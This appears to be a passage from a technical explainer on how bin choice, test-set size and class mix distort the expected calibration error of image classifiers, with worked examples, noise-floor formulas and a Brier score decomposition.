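*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) gives a smoother example for forecasts of a continuous quantity. The error swings from positive to negative and back 50 times over the range from 0 to 1, and its average size is 0.127. With 50 equal-width bins, each bin holds one full cycle, so the positive and negative errors cancel and the measured error is zero.

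Nixon and colleagues give a two-class example in which a model makes 450 wrong predictions with confidence 0.52 and 550 correct ones with confidence 0.58. With ten equal-width bins, every prediction falls in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the mean confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so ECE is 0.003. With fifteen equal-width bins, an edge at 0.533 would separate the two groups, and ECE would be 0.465.

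### Why 15 bins can give a lower ECE than 10

ECE rose in that example, but going from 10 to 15 equal-width bins can also lower it, because the new bins aren't all subdivisions of the old ones. At the top of the range, the 10 bins have edges at 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and the 15 bins have edges at 0.8, 0.867, 0.933 and 1. The edge at 0.9 disappears, so images with confidences on either side of it can end up in the same bin.

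Suppose a model classifies 100 images with confidence 0.88 and gets 96 right, then classifies another 100 with confidence 0.92 and gets 84 right. It is underconfident by 0.08 on the first group and overconfident by 0.08 on the second. Ten equal-width bins separate the groups and give an ECE of 0.08. With fifteen equal-width bins, both groups fall in the same bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so ECE is zero.

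Subdividing existing bins never lowers the ECE, but increasing the number of equal-width bins only subdivides them if the new number is a multiple of the old one, as with 15, 30 and 60. Because 15 is not a multiple of 10, a library that defaults to 15 bins can report a lower ECE than one that defaults to 10 for the same predictions. Increasing the number by whole multiples shows how much overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within the original bins.

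### Confidences crowded near 1

Cancellation can happen only when images with different gaps share a bin. As Pavlovic notes, modern models' predictions often fall in the top few bins, and after fine-tuning nearly all of them may fall in the top one.

If a fine-tuned model has a mean confidence of 0.98, at least 70% of the images must fall in the top bin of 15 equal-width bins. That bin starts at 0.933, so every image outside it has a confidence at least 0.067 below 1. The average confidence is only 0.02 below 1, so at most 30% of the images can be outside the top bin.

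When nearly all images fall in the top confidence bin, ECE is close to the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy over all images, which is the ECE computed with one bin. It can exceed that gap by at most twice the amount that the other bins contribute to ECE. For example, if 95% of the images are in the top bin and the other bins have an average absolute gap of 0.1, weighted by image count, those bins contribute 0.005. A 15-bin ECE would then exceed the one-bin ECE by at most 0.01.

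The crowded bin also covers very different predictions. A confidence of 0.94 implies about one error in 17 images, and a confidence of 0.9999 implies one in 10,000. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined the top bin of a 100-layer DenseNet, a convolutional network with 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Across the whole bin, from 0.9 to 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.0215. But the model was right just 50% of the time when its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.91, and less than 73% of the time when it was between 0.90 and 0.96. Most of the images had confidences above 0.98, where the gap was small, so they dominated the average.

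These figures alone don't show that the network's ECE was too low. If the network was overconfident throughout the bin, splitting the bin would leave ECE unchanged. ECE would still be correct as an average, but a user who acts on a confidence of 0.905 couldn't tell from it how far off that confidence is.

### What equal-mass bins repair

Equal-mass bins put most of their edges where most of the images' confidences lie. When a model's confidences cluster near 1, many bins cover that range, so overconfidence and underconfidence there are less likely to cancel within a bin. Gupta and Ramdas note that equal-width bins typically give lower ECE values than adaptive ones.

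In the 1,000-image example, ten equal-mass bins hold 100 images each. The 100 images at 0.85 fill one bin and the 600 at 0.99 fill six, so the two groups stay separate and ECE is at least 0.0695. Five equal-mass bins do much worse, because each holds 200 images and the second-lowest combines the 100 images at 0.85 with 100 images between 0.6 and 0.8, where the model is overconfident. If the gap is 0.09 throughout that range, the gaps sum to +9 for those 100 images and −10 for the images at 0.85, which almost cancel. If the gaps in the other groups are also constant, ECE is 0.0515, barely above the original 0.0495.

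Equal-mass bins move the cancellation from the crowded part of the confidence range to the sparse part, because the lowest bin can be very wide after fine-tuning. Suppose that 92% of the 3,669 predictions on Pets had a confidence above 0.9, about the same share as for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier. About 294 predictions would fall below 0.9, and the lowest of 15 equal-mass bins would hold about 245 of them. A prediction with confidence 0.2 could then share a bin with one at 0.85.

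Nixon and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that where predictions are sparse, it may be better to compare only images with similar confidences and accept more noise. Ding and colleagues find equal-mass bins too inflexible for very uneven confidences and propose a different adaptive binning scheme. Using more equal-mass bins would also narrow the lowest bin, but would leave fewer images in each.

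### Experiments with more bins

Kumar and colleagues tested how much error the usual bins miss. They used VGG16, an older convolutional network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, and divided the 50,000 validation images into three parts. They used the first 20,000 to recalibrate the confidences by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve. They used another 5,000 to place equal-mass bins and the remaining 25,000 to measure the error, squaring the gap in each bin.

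*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* found that the measured error rose as bins were added, by more than its 90% confidence intervals could explain. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, and the paper concluded that the real error was at least twice as high. An appendix repeated the test with absolute gaps, which is ordinary ECE. The error again rose on ImageNet, with both equal-mass and equal-width bins. The absolute-gap results were inconclusive on CIFAR-10, where only 8,000 images were available for measurement and the error itself was smaller.

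This rise fits the theory, because finer bins give a tighter lower limit on the true error when each bin's accuracy is known exactly. But smaller bins also make the accuracy estimates noisier, so cancellation may not explain the whole rise. How far the result carries over to other models also depends on the fact that VGG16 had already been recalibrated. Recalibration removes most of a network's general overconfidence, and the remaining gaps between confidence and accuracy are smaller and more likely to have mixed signs. Wide bins hide the most error in this case because gaps of opposite sign cancel within a bin.

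Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, saw this contrast on a much larger scale. They evaluated 117,702 trained convolutional networks from NATS-Bench, a public collection of systematically varied designs, using nine bin counts from 5 to 500. ECE rose with the number of bins before and after temperature scaling, but far more steeply after. The ECE of the temperature-scaled networks had doubled at 100 bins and was five times as high at 500. After scaling, the networks' rankings at 100 and 500 bins were almost unrelated. The number of bins also mattered more for networks trained for only 12 epochs (passes through the training data) than for those trained for 200.

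Much of the fivefold rise is probably noise, so it doesn't measure how much error ordinary bins miss. Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature on 20% of the test images, which left 8,000 on CIFAR-10, an average of only 16 for each of 500 bins. The experiment does show that a low ECE after temperature scaling depends heavily on the bins, so it is risky to compare two such values from papers with different settings. Tao and colleagues recommend using a range of bin counts to compare recalibrated models.

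*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* reports, in an appendix, on 11 vision transformers, including a ViT-B/16, fine-tuned for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The models' ECE rankings before and after temperature scaling had little relation to each other, at any number of bins. Eleven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the study's larger set of convolutional networks showed the same pattern.

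### When the ranking changes

If a different choice of bins changed every model's ECE by the same proportion, comparisons between models would still be safe. Nixon and colleagues tested this with eight recalibration methods, which they applied to one Wide ResNet (a convolutional network) on CIFAR-10. They ranked the methods by 32 measures, one for every combination of five choices:

- equal-width or equal-mass bins
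- only the top class or all classes
- all classes pooled or each class separately
- with or without a cutoff for tiny probabilities
- absolute or squared gaps

Six of the eight methods came first on at least one measure. Temperature scaling ranked first on ordinary ECE but fifth on ECE with equal-mass bins. Changing only the placement of the bins could therefore change which method a recalibration paper reports as best.

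They also varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 and compared the resulting rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.59 for measures with equal-mass bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins. This is why they recommend equal-mass bins, though even at 0.59 the order can change a lot. All these rankings come from one network on one small dataset, and they don't show how much the methods differed.

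More reassuringly, Tao and colleagues found that ECE ranked their convolutional networks much as most other calibration measures did, including some that use no bins. The main exceptions were class-wise measures. Class-wise ECE with equal-mass bins even tended to reverse the ranking on the reduced ImageNet, and Tao and colleagues suspect that overly wide bins were the cause.

*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compares recalibration methods for models that assign a class to every pixel. With 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, ECE changed only slightly for most methods, and their ranking stayed the same. Each image supplies thousands of predictions, so noise affects ECE less than it would for a classifier tested on a few thousand photographs.

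These findings are compatible because networks that differ widely in overconfidence rank in roughly the same order by ECE whatever the bins, while recalibrated models with small remaining calibration gaps can easily change rank, especially on a small test set. A comparison of fine-tuning methods can fall into either case, depending on whether temperature scaling is applied first.

### Tiny changes in confidence

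A different objection applies even to the true calibration error, which doesn't depend on bins. This error can change enormously when a forecast moves from 60% to 59.999%. Gopalan and Hu (2025) argue in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a good measure should barely change in that case.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen et al., 2024) gives an example with two equally common kinds of input, one always in the positive class and the other never. A model that gives both a positive-class probability of 0.5 has a calibration error of zero, since half of these cases are positive. If the model instead gives 0.501 to the first kind and 0.499 to the second, the calibration error jumps to 0.499, because each probability now applies to only one kind of input.

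Binned ECE has a similar problem at its bin edges. An even number of equal-width bins has an edge at 0.5, which puts the two kinds in different bins and gives an ECE of almost 0.5. An odd number puts both in the middle bin, and ECE is close to zero. When Chidambaram and colleagues increased the number of bins from 1 to 100, ECE alternated between these values. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) also notes that jumps in the true error make it hard to estimate with the usual methods.

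Such jumps are possible for ordinary classifiers too. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the calibration error has no such jumps only if it equals the average distance between the model's probability for an input and the true probability for that input. For photographs with unambiguous labels, that distance is the mean of $|c_i - \hat{p}_i|$, which is the calibration error when each image has its own bin. Most classifiers have a calibration error well below this, so in principle an arbitrarily small change to their confidences could raise it sharply. But the change would have to separate right answers from wrong ones, and there is no reason to expect rounding or a little extra training to do that.

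The placement of bin edges affects ECE more when many predictions share the same confidence. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) describes this for language models that state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and mostly choose a few values such as 90, 95 and 100. For GPT-5.2 on a question-answering benchmark, ECE computed with 10 bins differed from ECE computed with 20 bins by up to about 13%. An image classifier's softmax confidences are spread more finely, so a small shift of an edge usually moves only a few images into a different bin.

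To find out whether the jumps affect real image models, Chidambaram and colleagues designed a version of ECE without them, logit-smoothed ECE. It has four steps:

1. Convert each confidence $p$ to a logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$.
2. Add a small random number to the logit and convert the result back to a confidence.
3. Estimate the accuracy at that confidence from all the test images, giving more weight to those with similar logits.
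4. Average the absolute gaps between confidence and estimated accuracy.

The size of the random numbers has the same role as the bin width. Nearby confidences always contribute to each other's estimates, so a tiny change in the model's outputs changes the result only slightly.

Chidambaram and colleagues compared binned ECE, using between 1 and 100 bins, with a smoothed version of it. They tested three pretrained convolutional networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a range of architectures on ImageNet, including one ViT. On CIFAR, binned ECE stayed nearly the same as the number of bins changed and was close to the smoothed version. The same model was best calibrated by both measures at every number of bins. On ImageNet, the two measures were almost identical for every model. Chidambaram and colleagues concluded that ECE's theoretical flaw may not matter in practice, but they called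 their evaluation far from comprehensive.

The agreement shows that the ECE values were stable, but not that they equalled the true calibration error. Like binning, smoothing averages over neighbouring confidences, so opposite gaps can cancel. In the example with two kinds of input, the smoothed error stays near zero although the true error is close to 0.5.

The range of bin counts is also informative because it started at one. With one bin, ECE is the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy. If ECE is nearly the same with 100 bins, the model must be overconfident almost everywhere or underconfident almost everywhere, so few errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin. Chidambaram and colleagues tested unmodified pretrained models, whereas Kumar and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues, found the strongest effects of bins after recalibration. A ViT fine-tuned on a small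 dataset and then temperature-scaled is closer to the recalibrated models.

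## How a small test set inflates ECE

A perfectly calibrated model almost never has an ECE of zero. Suppose a bin holds 100 independent test images, and the model's confidence and its true chance of being right are both 0.8 for each one. The number it classifies correctly varies by chance between test sets. It averages 80, with a standard deviation of 4, and is exactly 80 only about one time in ten. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 4 percentage points whether the model gets 84 right or 76. Over many test sets, the signed gaps would average zero, but ECE uses their absolute values, which average 3.2 points.

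This upward error is sampling bias. The noise floor is the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance on a test set of a given size. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, use the same term for the equivalent average in a version of ECE that weights bins by their width. They prove that this floor does not fall to zero as the test set grows if the number of bins grows just as fast, because each bin still holds few images.

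### Deriving the noise floor

For equal-mass bins, the derivation takes four steps:

1. For each image, take the confidence minus the mark of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). If the model is calibrated and the confidence is $p$, this difference averages zero and has variance $p(1-p)$. Let $v$ be the average of $p(1-p)$ over the images in a bin.
2. The gap in a bin of $k$ images is the average of $k$ such differences. If the images are independent, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{v/k}$.
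3. With enough images, the gap follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The average absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation.
4. With $M$ equal-mass bins and $n$ images, each bin holds $k = n/M$ images and has weight $1/M$. If $v$ is the same in every bin, the average ECE equals the average absolute gap in one bin.

Together these give

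$$\text{noise floor} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2Mv}{\pi n}}$$

For a calibrated model whose confidences are all near 0.8, $v$ is about 0.16. With 15 bins, the floor is 3.9% at 1,000 images and 1.2% at 10,000. With 100 bins and 1,000 images, it rises to about 10%. The floor halves with four times as many images and doubles with four times as many bins.

The table gives the floor for 15 equal-mass bins. The row for 1,880 images corresponds to the texture dataset DTD, and the row for 3,669 to Pets.

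| Test images | All confidences near 0.6 | Near 0.8 | Near 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 12.1% | 9.9% | 5.4% |
| 711 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| 1,880 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 3,669 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

A real model's confidences vary, which lowers the floor. For a calibrated model with accuracy $a$, the average of $p(1-p)$ over the test set equals $a(1-a)$ minus the variance of the confidences. Suppose a calibrated model has confidence 0.6 on half the images and 1 on the other half. Its accuracy is 80%, but the images with confidence 1 add no noise because the model is always right on them. With 15 bins and 1,000 images, its floor is about 2.4% instead of 3.9%.

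Under the same approximation, the ECE of a single test set varies around the floor with a standard deviation of about $0.6\sqrt{v/n}$, regardless of the number of bins. For 1,000 images and confidences near 0.8, this is 0.76 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE above 5.2% on about one test set in twenty. In simulations with squared gaps, Roelofs and colleagues also found no clear relation between the number of bins and the variance of the estimate.

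If bin sizes differ, each bin needs its own term. With $n_m$ images in bin $m$ and average variance $v_m$, the floor becomes

$$\text{noise floor} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sqrt{n_m v_m}$$

*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) derives this formula, approximating the confidences in each bin by the bin's centre. One of its models infers how many servers are working in a simulated queue. On 1,000 test cases, the model's ECE rose from 2.5% with 5 bins to 5.9% with 50. The floor rose from 1.9% to 5.6%, which accounts for nearly all of the increase, so the higher ECE is little evidence of miscalibration that the wider bins had hidden.

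The same arithmetic applies to the temperature-scaled networks of Tao and colleagues. Their ECE grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the number of bins rose from 100 to 500, and the floor alone would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2.

For a fixed number of bins and a fixed average of $p(1-p)$ over all images, the sum in the formula is largest when every bin contributes equally. The simpler equal-mass formula, with $v$ averaged over the whole test set, therefore gives an upper limit for any placement of the bins, as far as the normal approximation holds.

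### When the normal approximation fails

Step 3 requires enough right and wrong answers in each bin. A common rule of thumb, which *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* repeats, is to have at least five expected right answers and five expected wrong ones. This takes 25 images per bin at confidence 0.8 and 500 at 0.99. On Pets, 15 equal-mass bins hold about 245 images each, so a fine-tuned ViT with most of its confidences above 0.99 would have too few expected wrong answers in most bins.

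The formula is accurate in more cases than the rule suggests, because it estimates only the average size of the gap, not the whole distribution. For confidences close to 1, it stays within about 10% of the exact value as long as a bin has at least 0.2 expected errors. With fewer, it overestimates the floor. For ten images with confidence 0.99, the expected gap is 1.8 points, but the formula gives 2.5. The formula can also give too low a value, as it does for ten images with confidence 0.95, where it gives 5.5 points and the exact value is 6.0.

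Simulation avoids the approximation. Each run keeps the model's confidences, marks each image correct with a probability equal to its confidence, and computes ECE with the same bins. The average over a thousand runs is the noise floor for that set of confidences, and the spread shows how far above that floor a single result can fall by chance.

### A small medical test set

Medical test sets can be much smaller than Pets. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) fine-tunes four pretrained transformers on a public collection of 780 breast ultrasound images, each classed as normal, benign or malignant. If a fifth of the images go into the test set, a common choice, the test set has 156 images, and 15 equal-mass bins hold 10 or 11 each.

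If a perfectly calibrated model had all its confidences near 0.8, its ECE on those 156 images would average 9.7% by exact calculation, and about one test set in twenty would give roughly 13% or more. At confidences near 0.9, the average would be 7%. An ECE of 8 or 10% on a test set like this is therefore not evidence of miscalibration.

Using fewer bins helps to a limited extent. With confidences near 0.8, five bins lower the floor to 5.7%. A single bin lowers it to 2.6%, but ECE is then just the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

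The true floor may be even higher, because the 780 images come from 600 patients. The model is likely to classify two scans of the same lesion either both correctly or both incorrectly. When both scans fall in the same bin, that bin's accuracy is noisier than the formula implies. The same applies to any test set with several photographs of one animal, plant or street.

### Simulating a calibrated ResNet

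Roelofs and colleagues measured sampling bias using realistic confidences. They fitted a smooth curve to the confidences of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and drew 200 confidences from it. They marked each simulated prediction correct with probability equal to its confidence, so the true calibration error was zero. They then computed the binned error with 15 equal-width bins and repeated the procedure a million times. The binned errors were systematically far above zero.

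These experiments use squared gaps, which give nearly empty bins much more influence on the result. The fitted confidences average 0.983, so about 187 of the 200 predictions fall in the top bin and the other 13 or so are scattered over the bins below it. A prediction with confidence 0.6 may well be alone in its bin. If it is wrong, the gap is 0.6, which adds only 0.3 points to ordinary ECE because the bin holds one image in 200. In the root mean square version, this bin alone would make the result 4.2%, since $\sqrt{0.6^2/200} = 0.042$. For the fitted distribution, ordinary ECE averages about 1.7%, and the root mean square version averages between 6 and 7%.

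Squaring therefore also gives more weight to bins with hardly any images. Equal-width bins isolate the rare low-confidence predictions in such bins, while equal-mass bins group them together. For this simulated ResNet, equal-mass bins would lower the floor of ordinary ECE from 1.7% to about 1%. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-mass bins across ten networks, whereas *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* found a higher floor with them. The two results need not conflict, since the floor depends on how a model's confidences are distributed.

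A larger test set reduced the bias but didn't remove it. With 5,000 images, the equal-width estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could still be 2 points too high. In a separate simulation with evenly spread confidences, Roelofs and colleagues measured how large a calibration error must be for a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate to reliably distinguish it from zero. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 images, and with fewer than 500 images the error had to be above 10%.

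### Why one cannot subtract the floor

Sampling bias shrinks as the true gap grows, so subtracting a floor of 3% from an ECE of 8% would overcorrect. If a bin is overconfident by 10 points and the noise is about 4 points, chance will make the measured gap larger or smaller but will rarely change its sign. The errors therefore still average out after taking the absolute value.

Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, give a formula that covers both cases. If a bin has a true gap of size $\mu$ and its measured gap has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average measured size is approximately

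$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)} + \mu\,\big[1 - 2\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)\big]$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. At $\mu = 0$, the second term vanishes and the first is the noise floor for that bin. When $\mu$ is several times $\sigma$, the first term vanishes and the result is $\mu$. With $\sigma$ at 4 points, as in the bin of 100 images at the start of the section, the formula gives these values:

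| True gap (points) | Average measured gap (points) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 0.1 |

A small test set therefore makes well-calibrated models hard to tell apart. A true gap of 2 points raises the measured ECE by only 0.4 points compared with no gap. Subtracting the floor of 3.2 from the last row would leave 4.9, when the true gap is 8, so estimators that correct the bias have to do more than subtract the floor.

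The effect also distorts measurements of how much a correction helps. Suppose temperature scaling reduces the gap in every such bin from 8 points to 2. The measured ECE falls from 8.1% to 3.6%, an improvement of 4.5 points instead of 6. Gruber and Buettner compared several recalibration methods on test sets of increasing size and found that the common calibration measures could greatly overstate or understate the methods' benefit. They also showed that the expected ECE falls as the test set grows, and falls fastest for the best-calibrated models.

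Calibration results from test sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. A model with an ECE of 4% on 700 images may be better calibrated than one with an ECE of 3% on 10,000.

### Accuracy and sampling bias

Two perfectly calibrated models can have different average ECEs on the same test set because one model's answers can be noisier than the other's. In the earlier table, the floor on 1,880 images is 3.5% for a calibrated model with 60% accuracy and all its confidences near 0.6, but 1.6% for one with 95% accuracy and all its confidences near 0.95.

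Minderer and colleagues derive the bias for squared gaps, where it has an exact form. Let $A$ be 1 if a prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $C$ be its confidence. In a bin with $n_i$ images, the squared gap is too large on average by

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\Big(\mathbb{V}[A] + \mathbb{V}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A]\Big)$$

where all three terms refer to images in that bin. The bracket is the variance of confidence minus correctness, which is $v$ in the earlier formula. Here the model need not be calibrated.

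The first term, $\mathbb{V}[A]$, is $a(1-a)$ for a bin with accuracy $a$. It falls from a maximum of 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. If the model tends to be more confident on the images it gets right, the covariance is positive, which reduces the bias. Minderer and colleagues argue that more accurate models have less bias both because the variance is lower and because their confidences follow correctness more closely. In narrow bins, the lower variance matters more because the confidences hardly vary. Gruber and Buettner's formula leaves out the covariance, so it slightly overstates the noise in wide bins where accuracy rises with confidence.

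The difference in bias can reverse a conclusion. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for a family of large ResNets called BiT, which varied in size, pretraining data and length of pretraining. All were fine-tuned on ImageNet and temperature-scaled, and the measurements used the same 40,000 images throughout. Only the number of bins changed:

| Equal-mass bins | Images per bin | Highest possible noise floor at 80% accuracy |
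|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2,667 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 400 | 1.6% |
| 5,000 | 8 | 11.3% |

The last column comes from the formula for the floor, with all confidences set to 0.8. In each plot, the models lay close to a straight line, but the slope changed sign as the number of bins increased. The larger and more accurate BiT models tended to have higher ECE with 100 bins, but the less accurate models did with 5,000. ECE in the 5,000-bin plot ranged from roughly 6 to 12%, about what chance alone would produce with eight images per bin, so it mostly reflected how often each model was wrong.

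A test set of 800 images with 100 bins has eight images in each bin, the same as 40,000 images with 5,000 bins, which nobody would choose. Because the ranking of models by ECE can change with the version of ECE used, Minderer and colleagues recommend looking at accuracy and calibration together. The set of models that no other model beat on both rarely changed with the version.

### Choosing the number of bins

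Adding bins reduces binning bias but increases sampling bias, so an intermediate number of bins gives the smallest total error. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, this number grew with the size of the test set and also depended on the model. For perfectly calibrated models, it was four or fewer, because there were no gaps between confidence and accuracy for wide bins to average out.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, work out how fast the best number should grow. They assume that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, by at most $L$ times the change in confidence. With $M$ equal-width bins, confidences in the same bin differ by at most $1/M$, so the binning bias is at most $(1+L)/M$. The sampling bias is at most a constant times $\sqrt{M/n}$. In full, the expected error of binned ECE is at most

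$$\frac{1+L}{M} + \sqrt{\frac{2M\ln 2}{n}}$$

The first term falls as $M$ grows and the second rises. They are similar in size when $M^{3/2}$ is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so the best $M$ is proportional to $n^{1/3}$. Equal-mass bins lead to the same rule. The proof is for two-class prediction, but top-label ECE has the same form, with "right" and "wrong" as the two outcomes.

In their experiments, Futami and Fujisawa set the number of bins to the cube root of $n$, rounded down. This gives 5 bins for 156 images, 10 for 1,000, 15 for the 3,669 images of Pets, 21 for 10,000 and 34 for 40,000. The usual 15 bins are thus reasonable for a few thousand images but too many for a few hundred.

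The theory is a better guide to how fast the number of bins should grow than to the number of bins to use. If $L$ is 1 and $n$ is 1,000, the bound is lowest at about 23 bins, not 10, and even then guarantees only that the error is below 27%. Actual errors are usually much smaller, since the bound has to hold for the worst model that satisfies the assumption.

With the best number of bins, the guaranteed error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many images and reducing it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many. The error in accuracy shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so the same reductions take four times and a hundred times as many. Halving the guaranteed error on Pets would take more than 29,000 labelled test images. Futami and Fujisawa argue that binning cannot achieve a faster rate even if the accuracy curve is smoother than they assume.

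Any estimate of calibration error has to assume something about how accuracy varies with confidence. If accuracy could jump freely between neighbouring confidence levels, no finite test set would reveal it, because almost no two images share a confidence. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give a precise version of this for two-class models and squared gaps. If a model's outputs cover some interval around 0.5, then for any estimator there are data on which its average estimate differs from the true error by at least about 0.125, however large the test set.

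Detecting miscalibration is easier than measuring it, and it tolerates more bins. For the oscillating error described by Kipnis, a suitable test on 5,000 forecasts can use up to 303 bins before its error rates become too high, compared with 17 bins if the number were set to the cube root of 5,000.

One bin is enough to measure the ECE of a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, and it also gives the least noise. The cube-root rule matters more after temperature scaling, because the remaining gaps between confidence and accuracy are mixed in sign, but these gaps are small and easily lost in the noise. The temperature-scaled ResNet of Guo and colleagues had an ECE of 1.26% on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, with 15 bins and an accuracy of about 73%. A perfectly calibrated model with that accuracy could have an average ECE as high as 1.4% on the same number of images.

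## Low ECE with poor accuracy

A model can have an ECE of zero without using the image. Pavlovic gives an example with ten pictures, of which seven show cats, two show dogs and one shows a toad. A model that answers "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7 is right on seven of them. All ten predictions have the same confidence, so they share a bin, and that bin's accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.7.

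If 70% of all pictures show cats, this model's true calibration error is also zero, so changing the bins or using a larger test set would not expose the problem. Weather forecasting has the same problem. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, points out that the long-run frequency of an event is always a calibrated forecast, though few people would call it informative.

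### Always naming the commonest class

Medical datasets often have one very common class. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes 10,015 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions in seven classes, including 6,705 of nevi (ordinary moles) and 1,113 of melanomas. A model that always answers "nevus" with a confidence of 0.6695 is right on 66.95% of the images and misses every melanoma, but its ECE on the whole dataset is practically zero.

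In practice, one would take the frequency of nevi from the training images. If the test set is a random fifth of the dataset, the share of nevi in the training and test sets differs by about 1 percentage point on average, and the model's ECE equals that difference. Many fine-tuned networks have a higher ECE.

This low value depends on the test set having the same mix of classes as the training set. *DM–AHR*, which uses a diffusion model to remove hair from skin images, reserves 100 HAM10000 images from each class for testing. On such a test set, a model that always answers "nevus" is right on only one image in seven, and its ECE is 52.7%.

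The mix also varies within HAM10000, which combines four collections:

| Collection | Images | Nevi | Share of nevi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer practice in Queensland | 2,259 | 803 | 35.5% |
| Vienna, scanned slides | 439 | 350 | 79.7% |
| Vienna, current database | 3,363 | 1,832 | 54.5% |
| Vienna, follow-up system for moles | 3,954 | 3,720 | 94.1% |

The constant model is overconfident by 31 points on the Queensland images and underconfident by 27 points on the images from the follow-up system. These gaps cancel in the combined dataset. Smaller bins could not separate the two groups of images, because the model gives every image the same confidence.

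### A new head before training

A vision transformer can also have low ECE and poor accuracy before fine-tuning starts. Dosovitskiy and colleagues set the head's initial weights to zero, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$, so all 37 breeds in Pets are tied. Most software resolves a tie by returning the first class, so the model assigns every animal to the same breed.

The Pets test set has about 99 images per breed. If the first breed has 100, the untrained head's accuracy is 2.73%, its confidence is 2.70% and its ECE is about 0.02%. The noise floor on the same test set is 1.1% with confidences near 0.95 and 15 equal-mass bins. The untrained head has less noise because its predictions are nearly always wrong and all fall in one bin.

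The result depends on a balanced test set only because of how the software breaks ties. In HAM10000, the first class alphabetically by abbreviation is "akiec", a group of sun-related lesions with 327 images. Always choosing it would give 3.3% accuracy at 14.3% confidence, so ECE would be 11.0%. If the software broke ties at random, each image would have a one in seven chance of being labeled correctly, and ECE would be near zero for any mix of classes.

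ECE can then rise sharply as the model starts to learn. The first training step changes only the head, because a head of zeros passes no error signal back to the pretrained layers. The learning rate scales all the logits after this step by the same factor, so it affects the model's confidence but not its predicted class. With a very small learning rate, the model may classify many images correctly while its confidence is still close to 1/37. If its accuracy were 80%, ECE would be about 77%, so someone who chose a checkpoint by ECE alone would keep the untrained head.

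### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a stated probability and what happened, and lower is better. It can be split into parts, one of which measures calibration. To compare it with ECE, take the event "the prediction is correct". Let $A$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $C$ be the confidence, and let $\pi$ be the true chance of being right at that confidence. Let $a$ be the overall accuracy. The derivation has three steps:

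1. Write $C - A$ as $(C - \pi) + (\pi - A)$ and square it. Among images with the same confidence, $C - \pi$ is constant and $\pi - A$ averages zero, so the cross term vanishes on average.
2. Among those images, $(\pi - A)^2$ averages $\pi(1-\pi)$, the variance of an event with probability $\pi$.
3. Over all images, $\pi$ averages $a$, so $\pi(1-\pi)$ averages $a(1-a)$ minus the variance of $\pi$.

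This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(C-A)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-\pi)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(\pi-a)^2]}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The discrimination part measures how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. It is large if the model is nearly always right at some confidence levels and often wrong at others, and zero if accuracy is the same at every level. Bröcker proves that every strictly proper scoring rule can be split in the same way. A scoring rule is strictly proper if its expected value is best only when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

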